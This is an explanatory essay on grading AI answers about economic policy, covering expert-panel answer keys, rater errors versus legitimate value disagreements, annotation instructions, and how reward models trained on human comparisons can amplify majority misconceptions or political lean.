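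Two panelists who agreed with the statement made this point. Richard Schmalensee wrote that "all this depends on how health and well-being are valued, of course". Abhijit Banerjee said it depended on how we value the well-being of the less well off, which requires welfare weights as well as a value for health.

The wording also affects the result. The savings include money the government no longer pays to people who keep their insurance and now pay more for it, but the statement covers only the harm to people who can no longer afford insurance. A panelist could think the subsidies were worth having and still disagree with the statement as written.

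If a grader uses the 26 votes as the answer key, she will mark "the savings are worth the harm" as false and impose the majority's judgment of how much health is worth. She could instead check what the answer says about the number of uninsured, the effect on their health and the size of the savings. Other Clark Center panel statements need the same care, including those on whether forcing Amazon to sell Whole Foods would be "in the public interest" and whether raising European retirement ages in line with life expectancy has "net social benefits".

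### Do economists disagree about facts or values?

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that disagreements about policy come mostly from different predictions about its effects, rather than from different basic values. On the minimum wage, for example, he thought both sides wanted everyone to earn a living wage but disagreed about whether the law would help. If he was right, experts who agree on the facts should mostly agree on policy, and graders could reasonably use their vote as the correct answer even when the question is whether a policy should be adopted.

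Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998) tested this in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, using two surveys from 1996. They received replies from 65 specialists in labour economics and 69 in public economics, which covers taxes and government spending, at 40 leading American research universities. Each economist rated policy proposals from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favor", gave numerical estimates of relevant effects, and answered questions about values, such as how much they cared about equality compared with efficiency.

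At least three quarters of the respondents took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a gasoline tax increase of 25 cents a gallon. Respondents' policy views were much more closely related to their values than to their factual estimates. The typical correlation between values and policy views (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.53 among labour economists and 0.35 among public economists. The typical correlation between factual estimates and policy views was 0.18 for labour economists and 0.13 for public economists.

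The minimum wage, Friedman's own example, went badly for him. The labour economists' estimates of how many teenagers would lose their jobs accounted for 2.5% of the variation in their support for a higher minimum. Their values accounted for 51%, and adding the job estimates to the values improved the prediction by almost nothing. (Another survey from 1996, by Robert Whaples, did find less support among labour economists who expected larger losses, but it didn't take their values into account.)

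Economists' factual estimates mattered more for some other proposals. Those who thought state funding of schools would raise test scores were much more likely to favour it, and their factual estimates predicted their views on it better than their values did. Economists who attributed more of the gender pay gap to discrimination were more opposed to ending affirmative action.

The low correlations probably understate the influence of facts, because the same fact can push people in opposite directions. Suppose drivers cut back sharply when a tax makes gasoline more expensive. An economist who wants the tax to raise money without changing behaviour will like it less, while one who wants cleaner air will like it more. Both views depend on the same estimate of how drivers respond, but the correlation between that estimate and support for the tax can be zero when the two economists are counted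 together.

Some of the answers about values may also rest on factual beliefs, for example that redistribution does great damage to the economy. Fuchs and colleagues doubted this explanation but found it hard to devise a test to rule it out. The surveys are still strong evidence against using economists' verdicts as an answer key for factual questions.

The economists' numerical estimates were more useful. The median labour economist thought that a 10% increase in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment by 1%, which matched the leading review of the time. The middle half of the answers ran from no change to a loss of 3%. Medians on other questions also agreed well with published research. But individual economists were overconfident, and many gave 95% confidence intervals that didn't include even their colleagues' average estimate. A grading team that consults experts should therefore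 ask several of them for numbers and use the median and the spread.

### Why other surveys find consensus

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They examined the Chicago panel's votes on 80 questions up to October 2012 and found that only 6% of responses opposed the consensus. On 32 questions, nobody did. Agreement was greatest on questions with a large body of research. They found no sign of rival camps based on where the economists worked or had trained.

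Much of the difference comes from what the surveys asked. Fuchs and colleagues asked economists which policies they favoured, while the panel mostly judged statements about what a policy would do or why something had happened. Research can produce agreement on such statements without changing what people want. An earlier survey by Fuchs of 50 leading health economists supports this explanation, because it put both kinds of question to the same people. He measured disagreement on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (an even split). The health economists scored 0.52 on factual questions and 0.77 on policy questions.

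The two studies also defined agreement differently. Gordon and Dahl didn't count "uncertain" as opposition. When the panel considered the claim that the Federal Reserve's new policies would raise growth by at least one percentage point, 41% were uncertain and 54% disagreed. Gordon and Dahl treated this as a consensus because nobody agreed with the claim. When they counted every answer other than the most common one as dissent, the share of dissenting responses rose from 6% to 30%.

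On the second health insurance statement, only two of the 41 panelists opposed the majority, so by Gordon and Dahl's first definition there was almost complete consensus. But 63% agreed with the statement, less than the three quarters that Fuchs and colleagues required. A grader who reads that "economists agree" should find out whether the rest disagreed or just weren't sure.

### Matching the most common vote

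In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) used the Clark Center's votes as an answer key for language models. They gave 15 models 885 statements from the American, European and finance panels, and asked each model to answer as an expert academic economist. A model's answer counted as a match if it was the option on the panel's five-point scale that more experts chose than any other.

Match rates ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Most of the misses were narrow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched exactly on 59% of statements but was within one step of the most common vote on 97%. (All of these models are older than today's leading ones, which may score differently.)

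Part of the problem was that the models chose "strongly agree" for only 0.1% of their answers, while the experts chose it for 13.1% of theirs. If most experts strongly agree that a tariff will raise prices and a model merely agrees, its answer counts as wrong even though the economics is right. Accepting answers within one step of the experts' answer fixes this, but it also accepts "uncertain" when most experts agree. A grader who only needs to know whether the model agrees or disagrees could combine "agree" with "strongly agree" and keep "uncertain" separate.

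The models did worse when the experts were divided. The models' errors also increased over the years, but most of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the experts were. They conclude that models rely on a clear consensus in their training data. That may be true, but the most common vote is also harder for anyone to match when the votes are spread out. On the most contested third of the statements, two experts chose the same option only 31% of the time, compared with 47% on the most settled third.

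Gürdal and Torul warn that their measure doesn't distinguish agreeing with the dominant view from being correct. If 40% of the panel choose "agree" and the rest divide among the other options, a model that answers "uncertain" counts as wrong, even if it judged the evidence better than the 40% did. The panelists themselves matched the most common vote only 52% of the time on average, and 13 of the 15 models scored higher. Treating the most common vote as the correct answer would imply that leading economists are wrong about economics nearly half the time, which seems unlikely.

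A grading team also cannot get around the shortage of experts by polling several models. Two models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two experts, and models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same one. Five models that agree may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

For claims about what experts think, though, a vote is the right answer key. "Most of the Clark Center panel thought the harm from ending the subsidies would exceed the savings, but about a third were uncertain" is a factual claim, and a grader can check it by counting the votes. If the answer says "most economists" instead, the grader should remember that the panel is small and select.

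## Telling a rater's error from a legitimate disagreement

A grading team with a sound answer key can still get bad grades, because a rater may misread the answer, hold a mistaken belief or mark down a recommendation she dislikes. A rating error is a grade given for a reason that the rater would withdraw on reflection or that the evidence contradicts. A legitimate disagreement is a difference in grades that remains when raters agree on the relevant facts and understand the answer the same way. A 2 out of 7 could reflect either, so the team needs to know the rater's reason and have a way to test it.

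### Recognising a factual claim

Raters are unlikely to check a factual claim if they take it for an opinion. In *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), Pew Research Center asked 5,035 American adults to sort five factual statements and five opinions. Pew told them that a factual statement could be inaccurate, and that an opinion was still an opinion if they agreed with it. Most people sorted at least three of the five correctly in each set, which is only a little better than guessing.

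Political sympathies affected the sorting. One of the opinions was that a $15 federal minimum wage is essential for the health of the economy, and 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans classed it as factual. When people mistook a factual statement for an opinion, they usually disagreed with it. So a rater who writes "that's just an opinion" may think the claim is false, in which case somebody should check it.

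Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, used the same ten statements and two new ones in a 2019 survey of 2,500 Americans. Of those surveyed, 45.7% got six or fewer of the twelve right, no better than chance. If everyone had guessed by coin toss, about 61% would have scored that low, so the public did show some skill. Only 26% recognised the false claim "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a factual statement. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who say this are wrong but entitled to their opinion.

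They also separated errors that favoured a person's own party from other errors. People with more education and more knowledge of current events made fewer errors overall, but almost as many partisan errors as other people. Better-educated raters might therefore sort claims more accurately and still favour their own side.

Some of these errors are defensible, especially on economic subjects. The statement about the $15 minimum wage contains a prediction that evidence could count against, but people have to decide what counts as a healthy economy. "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient" also mixes fact and judgment. Someone who noticed the factual part of either statement and chose "factual" got no credit. Misclassifying the statement about the age of the Earth can't be defended in this way.

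When people sort a statement as fact or opinion, they may also be using the answer to show what they think of it. Graham and Yair tested this in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, with four experiments on 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Political opponents sorted statements more similarly when they were first asked whether they agreed with a statement or thought it was accurate. Graham and Yair estimate that the usual format inflates the gap between opponents by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel.

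But people did not sort the statements more accurately. Some had known the right label and chosen the wrong one to make a point, while others had chosen the right label only because it suited their side. A grading form could use the same order, asking whether the rater agrees with the recommendation before asking about the facts. This might make the grades less partisan, but it probably wouldn't make them more accurate.

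### Paying people to be accurate

If raters sometimes give answers they don't believe, paying them for correct answers might reveal what they do believe. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered small payments for correct answers to factual questions that tend to divide Democrats and Republicans, and also for answering "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. They concluded that the apparent gap in factual beliefs may be more illusory than real, because some people give the answer that makes their party look good. They also found that people often recognise when they don't know the answer, which raters can't report on a form that offers only "accurate" and "inaccurate".

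Researchers dispute why Republicans' and Democrats' answers differ less when correct answers earn money. Suppose a Republican says that unemployment rose under a Democratic president, but gives the correct figure when offered a dollar for a correct answer. He may have known the figure all along. Or he may have had no figure in mind and based his first answer on his low opinion of the president, then thought harder when offered money. He may also have looked the figure up. He was hiding an accurate belief only in the first case.

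In a 2025 experiment, Matthew Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet published, so they could not look up the answers (Dolan, 2025, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*). Some could earn a $2 bonus for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the bonus and 0.38 with it, a change small enough to be due to chance. People who could earn the bonus spent longer on the questions, which suggests they tried harder.

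Graham concluded that the partisan gap was mostly genuine in this case, and told Dolan that about 40% of earlier published estimates had also found no clear effect. When Stantcheva paid people for accurate answers about taxes, their errors barely changed either. The effect of payment probably depends on the question. Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found in daily Gallup data that politics was most likely to influence answers to questions about society as a whole, and had less effect on answers about people's own finances. Raters of policy answers mostly judge claims about society as a whole.

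A bonus for accuracy can improve the grades of a rater who already knows the facts, but a rater who sincerely holds a false belief needs evidence. The bonus also has to depend on a sound answer key, because paying raters for matching the majority rewards them for guessing what their colleagues think.

### When a bad impression becomes an error mark

Raters can also recognise that a claim is factual but misjudge it because of their impression of the rest of the answer. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models that are now long out of date. One group of online workers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors. A different group gave each one an overall score from 1 to 5.

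A model had written some of the texts for a different request. A worker might see a guide to repotting a fern, for example, where the user had asked how to remove a wine stain. The guide is useless to that user, but the mismatch doesn't make its claims about ferns any less true. Workers were told to judge the facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in the misplaced texts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the workers formed a bad first impression and then found errors to match it.

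In policy grading, a recommendation that offends the rater might have the same effect. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the misplaced texts were irrelevant rather than disagreeable. But it does mean a team can't assume that raters tick the "factual error" box only for factual errors.

Tone also affected which errors workers marked. Hosking and colleagues had models produce assertive and cautious texts without telling the workers, then compared the workers' marks with their own careful marking of a sample, which they acknowledge was not strictly unbiased. The workers missed more factual errors in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. An answer that flatly states that a higher minimum wage will eliminate no jobs may therefore get fewer error marks than one that includes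 the range of estimates and the uncertainty.

The overall scores were an even weaker guide to accuracy. A factual error lowered a text's score much less than a refusal to answer did. Workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Refusals are easier to spot because workers don't have to check any facts.

### Asking for reasons, then asking again

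Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, developed a procedure, VariErr, that uses raters' reasons to separate errors from valid differences in judgment. Their four raters worked on sentence inference. They read one sentence, assumed it was true, and decided whether a second sentence followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The 500 items came from a collection in which earlier raters had disagreed about every item. The procedure has four steps:

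1. Each rater gives an item one or more labels and writes a one-sentence reason for each. The four raters wrote 1,933 reasons.
2. The raters wait at least a month, by which time they may not remember which reasons were theirs.
3. Each rater sees all the reasons for an item without names, including their own, and says whether each one makes sense for its label. Four raters judging 1,933 reasons made 7,732 judgments.
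4. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the raters who chose it still accepts their own reason.

One item had two sentences about preprints, the advertising inserts that come with a newspaper. In the first, the price might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and in the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. Two raters chose "neither" because the first sentence gives only the lowest price. One chose "contradicts" because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, and another chose "follows". In the second round, the raters who had chosen "contradicts" and "follows" rejected their own reasons, so both labels counted as errors. Two of the other three raters had accepted the reason for "contradicts", so a vote among them would have kept that label.

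In total, raters withdrew 221 of their 1,933 reasons, or about 11%. Counting each label once per item, 129 of the 878 labels turned out to be errors. Agreement among the raters, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, changed as follows:

| Labels included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 0.35 |
| Labels with a reason that its own writer still accepted | 0.50 |
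| Labels with a reason that at least two of the other three raters accepted | 0.69 |

Part of the rise to 0.69 would have happened whether or not the colleagues were right, because discarding the labels they reject makes the remaining labels agree better. The self-check is more informative because raters had no obvious reason to reject their own labels unless they had changed their minds, though reading their colleagues' reasons may have influenced them.

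After the colleagues' check, items still had 1.28 labels on average, and Weber-Genzel et al. regard this remaining disagreement as legitimate. Raters were also reluctant to give up the noncommittal label, "neither". Of the 153 reasons for it that failed at least one of the two checks, 92 failed only the colleagues' check. A grader who marks an economic claim as "unproven" might be just as reluctant to change that label.

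The procedure is slow. Each rater spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item for the four raters combined. A grading team would probably use it only for a sample of answers, or for those with unusually scattered grades. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested automatic ways of finding errors. GPT-4 was the best of these but did worse than people. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one might be able to pick out which grades to recheck.

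### What may not carry over to economics

Raters need evidence from outside the answer to judge an economic claim, whereas in sentence inference the text contains nearly everything they need. Raters who share a misconception can also approve each other's reasons.

Having colleagues check a rater's reasons could raise agreement and make the grades worse. For example, about 70% of Americans don't expect more housing to lower prices or rents, according to Elmendorf's summary. Suppose a team picks four raters at random from the public, and each accepts any reason that fits their own belief. If one of them marks "more building would lower rents" as false, there is a 78% chance that at least two of her three colleagues will accept her reason. If she correctly marks it as true, the chance is only 22%.

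People's predictions about housing supply are so unstable that a rater who rejects the reason she gave a month earlier may only have guessed again. The self-check would still count this as a change of mind on reflection.

VariErr can therefore identify errors a rater would withdraw, but not errors she sincerely believes. To catch those, the team has to compare each factual reason with the answer key before counting votes.

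When a rater's reason is based on values, the team should change the second-round question and ask whether the reason would justify the grade if someone accepted it. Colleagues can say yes to that without sharing the rater's values. For example, a rater might give a low grade to an answer in favour of higher taxes and write that people are entitled to whatever they earn. A colleague who thinks otherwise may say that this makes no sense, even though it plainly supports the low grade.

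### Four raters and one low grade

Suppose a user asks whether a state should raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15, and a model answers:

> Yes. Low-paid workers would earn more and very few would lose their jobs, so the state should do it.

Four raters give this answer 2 out of 7. The team asks for their reasons and shows them those reasons again a month later. It then asks anyone who still stands by their reason what grade they would have given if a reliable study of this particular increase had found that one in a hundred restaurant workers lost their jobs and no more restaurants closed than usual.

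| Rater | Reason for the 2 | Grade in the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa | "Paying staff $15 more an hour would ruin any café" | Not asked, because she withdrew her reason |
| Sam | "A fifth of restaurant workers would lose their jobs" | 6 |
| Vera | "The state shouldn't overrule a wage that two adults have agreed on" | 2 |
| Will | "Small restaurants would close" | 2 |

Rosa misread the question. The increase is $3 an hour, and she sees this as soon as she looks again. Her grade was a rating error, and finding it required no knowledge of economics.

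Sam's grade depends on a factual belief, so the team can check it. His figure is far higher than the typical study in Dube and Zipperer's review would imply, and unless he can explain why this state is so different, his grade is a rating error too. If he had instead written that a minority of studies find large losses and the answer should have said so, he would have been right, and the other raters might have been too generous.

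Vera's grade doesn't change. Given her reason, she and a supporter of the increase could agree on every job gained or lost and still grade the recommendation differently, so their disagreement is legitimate. But as with Sen's test, trying one imagined fact can't show that no fact would change her grade.

Will gave a factual reason for his grade, but the grade stays the same when the fact changes. He may have another reason that he didn't mention, he may not have taken the imagined study seriously, or he may have disliked the answer and written down the first respectable objection he thought of. The unchanged grade alone doesn't show that his objection is about values, so the team should ask him what else is wrong with the answer. If he says that higher wages would make meals too expensive for poor families, he has made another factual claim, and the team can ask whether his grade would change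 if meals stayed cheap.

Raters who liked the answer should also be asked for their reasons. A rater who gave it a 6, and would still give it a 6 if a fifth of restaurant workers lost their jobs, is not grading the answer's claim that "very few" would lose theirs. Teams that ask only dissatisfied raters for reasons will miss errors like this.

### Where the changed-fact question misleads

When people are asked how a fact changed their view, their answers depend heavily on the wording, and they often report the view itself. In 2017, a poll asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, and 29% said "more likely." Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that these voters meant they supported him anyway.

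If the team asks a rater "would evidence of small job losses change your grade?", she may say no because she dislikes the answer, without thinking about job losses at all. Sapienza and Zingales asked about a tax rebate in much the same way, so their figure of 17% who said they would change their minds is uncertain.

Graham and Coppock recommend splitting the "more or less likely" question in two. People first state their present view, then say what it would have been if they hadn't known the information. Graham and Coppock tested both forms against randomised experiments, in which some people received the information and others didn't. The corrected figures in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* show that the "more or less likely" question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the two-part question in three.

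For this reason, the team in the example recorded a grade first and then asked for a second grade in the imagined case. Even this is not fully reliable. Graham and Coppock, who treat such answers as people's beliefs about themselves, found that people are sometimes wrong about what they would have thought. Sam may sincerely predict a 6 and then give a 3 when he reads the actual study, perhaps because he has found fault with its methods. A rater may also choose an answer to seem open-minded or principled.

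When the evidence exists, the team can give a summary of it to a randomly chosen half of the raters before they grade, instead of relying on predictions. Suppose the average grade is 4.5 among those who read the summary and 3 among the others. With enough raters in each half, the difference shows that factual beliefs caused some of the low grades. It doesn't show which raters would have changed their minds, so the team still needs a rater's reasons to correct that rater's grade.

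### One standard or the raters' own views

Whether Vera did anything wrong also depends on what the team asked her to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Descriptive instructions invite raters to apply their own views, so the results resemble a detailed survey. Prescriptive instructions tell raters to apply one standard, set out in written guidelines, whether or not they agree with it.

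If the team asked Vera "do you personally think this is good advice?", her 2 is an accurate answer. If it told her to grade only the accuracy of the facts and the quality of the reasoning, her objection to minimum wages did not justify a low grade, and she should withdraw the 2 when somebody points this out.

Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment on hate speech. They divided 60 raters into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

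| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In the first group, raters would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, so the observed 73.9% is only about 7 percentage points above chance.

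The third group matters most for anyone writing grading criteria. Its raters were given a definition and a question about criteria, but they agreed no more than people asked for their personal feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to rely on their own views. A criterion such as "the answer is economically sound", even with a sentence of explanation, will probably have the same result. The team would think it had applied a standard, but the model would be learning from the raters' own opinions.

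Detailed guidelines can also produce agreement on something false. If they required raters to mark every claim of small job losses as an error, 20 careful raters might agree almost perfectly and all be wrong. But written guidelines are visible, as Röttger and colleagues point out, so an economist who reads them can object.

Disagreements are harder to interpret with descriptive instructions. Two different grades may reflect different values, or one rater may have misread the answer, as Rosa did, and the grades alone don't show which. So it is especially useful to collect raters' reasons and return to them later. The team also has to decide whose views it wants and recruit enough of those people. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of opinion on each item takes dozens or even hundreds of raters. Reducing the results to a majority vote would then discard the minority views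 the team had paid to collect.

The case for a single standard is strong for factual claims, because the number of jobs lost doesn't depend on who is grading. The choice is harder for recommendations. A company that wants to know how people differ over minimum wages should ask raters for their own views and keep the full spread of grades. If it wants a model that doesn't favour Vera's values or her opponents', it has to make even-handedness the written standard and ask raters to apply it even when they disagree. Choosing that standard is itself a value judgment, and some raters may reasonably reject it.

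## What a model learns when facts and values are confused

If a team never asks Rosa, Sam, Vera and Will for their reasons, it trains the model on four identical grades, with nothing to distinguish Sam's mistake about jobs from Vera's principle.

### One score for two kinds of majority

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about housing. Answer A says that building more homes in a region would raise rents, and answer B says it would lower them. Sixty raters prefer A because they hold a common misconception. The same raters then compare two answers about taxing high earners. Both make the same predictions about work and revenue, but A recommends a higher rate. Sixty raters prefer A because they put little weight on an extra dollar for a top earner.

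The formula that links scores to choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, can be turned round to give the difference in scores:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the share of raters who prefer A. With $P = 0.6$ on both questions, the reward model receives the same difference for each, $\ln(0.6/0.4)$ or about 0.41, even though one majority is mistaken about rents and the other has a view about fairness.

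A split this close is realistic. Two raters picked at random from a group divided 60/40 would agree 52% of the time. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators, and contested policy questions probably divide people more than the average prompt does.

Further training can turn a narrow majority into a near-certainty. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the result of this training. The probability of each answer is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high scores, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If A scores 0.41 higher than B, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $1.5^{\beta}$. A model that started out giving A and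 B equally often would then give A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 5$ and 98% with $\beta = 10$. With $\beta = 10$, nearly everyone who asked about housing would get the false claim, and nearly everyone who asked about tax would get the majority's preference.

A developer could correct the result on rents by grading against a sound answer key instead of majority opinion, but a developer who wants a different result on tax has to decide whose views should count or train the model to present both views.

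### What comparisons leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model. It covers differences in what raters want, lapses in their reasoning, and different readings of the instructions. A misconception about rents and a low welfare weight on landlords would both count, and the mathematics is the same for both.

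The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from poor families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and reading about the grants makes each of them one unit worse off, while each of the others gains 20 units. The average gain across all users is 3.2 units. But users prefer the answer that omits the grants in 80% of comparisons, so the answer that mentions them scores 1.39 points lower, and training makes the chatbot mention them less often.

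Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to the raters, because a comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. That leaves out much of what matters in economic policy, since a rater who would lose her home under a reform and a rater who would find it mildly annoying each contribute one choice.

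The score may not follow the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by how often each one wins on average, a voting rule called the Borda count. Suppose 100 raters see three answers about raising the minimum wage. A is in favour, B is against and well argued, and C is against and badly argued. Fifty-five raters want the increase and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 45 oppose it and rank them B, C, A.

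| Answer | Average share of comparisons won | If supporters of A pretend that C is better than B |
|---|---|---|
| A (in favour) | 55% | 55% |
| B (against, well argued) | 72.5% | 45% |
| C (against, badly argued) | 22.5% | 50% |

With honest rankings, B gets the highest score although most raters prefer A, because B beats C every time. A's supporters can put A first by ranking C, the badly argued answer, above B, the well-argued one. The reward model then also learns to favour a bad argument over a good one. Raters have a similar incentive to tick "inaccurate" on a well-argued answer that they oppose.

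Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about avoiding harm. In one version of their method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for the harm comparisons, but only 53% for the two together. The drop showed that something was missing from the data, although nothing in the data indicated that there were two standards.

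The same method could flag policy questions that divide raters. But the team couldn't tell from a wide range of scores whether raters disagree about a policy's effect on jobs or about its fairness, so it would still need their reasons.

The experiment also shows a problem with combining two standards in one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained only on the harm comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for about 4% of these prompts. One trained on both sets did so for 25%, because the harmful answers were usually more "helpful". If one score covers both accuracy and how much raters like a recommendation, a recommendation they like can likewise offset a false claim about tariffs.

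### When values count as facts

Suppose raters mark "people are entitled to what they earn" as inaccurate because they disagree with it. A reward model trained on these marks will score the sentence low, as it would a factual error. The language model may then learn to write that "the evidence supports a top tax rate of 73%". In the earlier example, that rate suits only someone who gives top earners no weight, so Ana would think she had misunderstood the economics.

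Raters' outlook can affect the trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on every rating, including those that conflicted, reduced toxic language about 53% more than training on the majority's view. But the prompts were about gender, so the experiment doesn't show how large such effects would be for answers about tariffs or rents.

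### What reward models trained on facts preferred

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to remove raters' preferences by training reward models to score true statements high and false ones low. The statements came from four collections: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and simple facts written by other models. They used each collection with three sizes of Pythia, an openly available model, for a total of 12 combinations.

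They then had these reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. The left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations. The lean usually grew with model size, although even the largest model was tiny by today's standards.

Fulay and colleagues had not expected this, and they looked for simple explanations. They had removed the training examples that touched on politics, which made up at most about 2% of any collection. They also trained a much simpler model that used only runs of up to three words, to check whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared a style. A shared style could explain the lean for the facts written by models, but not for the other three collections.

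The lean varied by topic. On labor unions, left-leaning statements scored about 0.23 points higher than right-leaning ones, and on climate change they scored about 0.07 higher. On taxation, right-leaning statements scored about 0.03 higher.

The political statements mix facts with values, so higher scores for the left-leaning ones would not show that the facts lean left. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls a universal basic income necessary to address inequality and give everyone financial security. The right-leaning one says that it "discourages work and creates dependency on government assistance". Whether it discourages work is a factual question. "Necessary" combines a goal with the factual claim that nothing else would achieve it, and "dependency" both describes people receiving money and expresses disapproval. A higher score for the left-leaning statement could reflect evidence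 about work, sympathy for the goal or a dislike of harsh language.

In another pair, one statement is that the law should require paid family leave and the other is that employers should decide. Neither is true or false, so preferring one can't be a matter of accuracy. The reward model scores both anyway, because it has no output for "not applicable". So we can't tell from the result whether the models were scoring the facts in the statements or the values.

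Hagendorff (2025) cites the result in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* to argue that models trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. He suggests that truthfulness pushes models leftward because liberals are more likely to accept the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate and public health. If that were the main reason, we would expect an especially large lean on climate change. But the lean was more than three times as large on labor unions, where much of the dispute is about how to divide income and power between workers and owners.

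The other half of Hagendorff's argument is about values. He says companies train models to prevent harm and treat people fairly, but not to respect authority or tradition, which conservatives value more. He may be right, but that would be the companies' choice, not something honesty requires.

Later work suggests that part of the lean may come from pretraining rather than from the facts or the raters. In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge amount of text, and developers then build the reward model from it. Christian and colleagues compared how ten reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, scored answers to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the Llama version scored "Freedom"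 highest.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original Gemma and Llama models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Fulay and colleagues built all their reward models on Pythia, so the models may have inherited a lean from Pythia that the true and false statements only revealed.

The political leaning found in a reward model also depends on the test used. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared the preferences of seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The closest match was with people from the South who had less formal education, which is not what one would expect if the models simply had a left-wing bias. UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project were in Yang's study and were also among the ordinary reward models that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left.

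### How models weigh jobs, prices and growth

A model's values are easier to see when the facts are fixed in advance. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) asked models to act as a minister or central bank governor and score a proposed policy from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). Each scenario included forecasts for seven outcomes, so the model did not have to predict what the policy would do. Each forecast had two possible values, which gave 128 combinations for each of five kinds of policy. Chupilkin ran every scenario 100 times on GPT-4o mini, collecting 64,000 replies.

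| Outcome | Change in the forecast | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | From near 5% to a higher rate | −16 |
| Environmental harm | From falling to rising pollution | −14 |
| Income inequality | Gini index up 2 points instead of down 2 | −14 |
| Financial stability | Higher risk of trouble at banks | −13 |
| Public debt | From below 60% to 90% of national income | −9 |
| Inflation | From near 2% to 5% | −7 |
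| Growth | A boost of 2 percentage points instead of 0.5 | +3 |

(The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has everything.)

Chupilkin calls these priorities left of centre, but the ranking depends partly on the size of the changes he chose. The growth forecasts differ by 1.5 percentage points and the inflation forecasts by 3. Per percentage point, growth is worth about 2.0 points on the scale and inflation about 2.4, so the model weighted them almost equally. A larger difference between the growth forecasts might have moved growth up the ranking.

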